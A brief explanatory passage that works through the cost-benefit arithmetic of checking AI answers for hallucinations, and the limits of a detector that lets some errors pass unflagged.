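If a check costs 2 cents and catches 90% of hallucinations, and each missed hallucination costs $1, checking is worthwhile for any answer with more than about a 2.2% chance of being a hallucination. If each miss costs $100, the threshold falls to 0.022%, and checking every answer is probably worthwhile.

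The outside check can't correct errors that the detector doesn't flag. In the example, 10 of the 802 unflagged answers are hallucinations, and they may include the false beliefs that internal metrics are worst at detecting. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers would show how common such errors are, but the sample would have to be large, because 100 answers would contain only about one hallucination.
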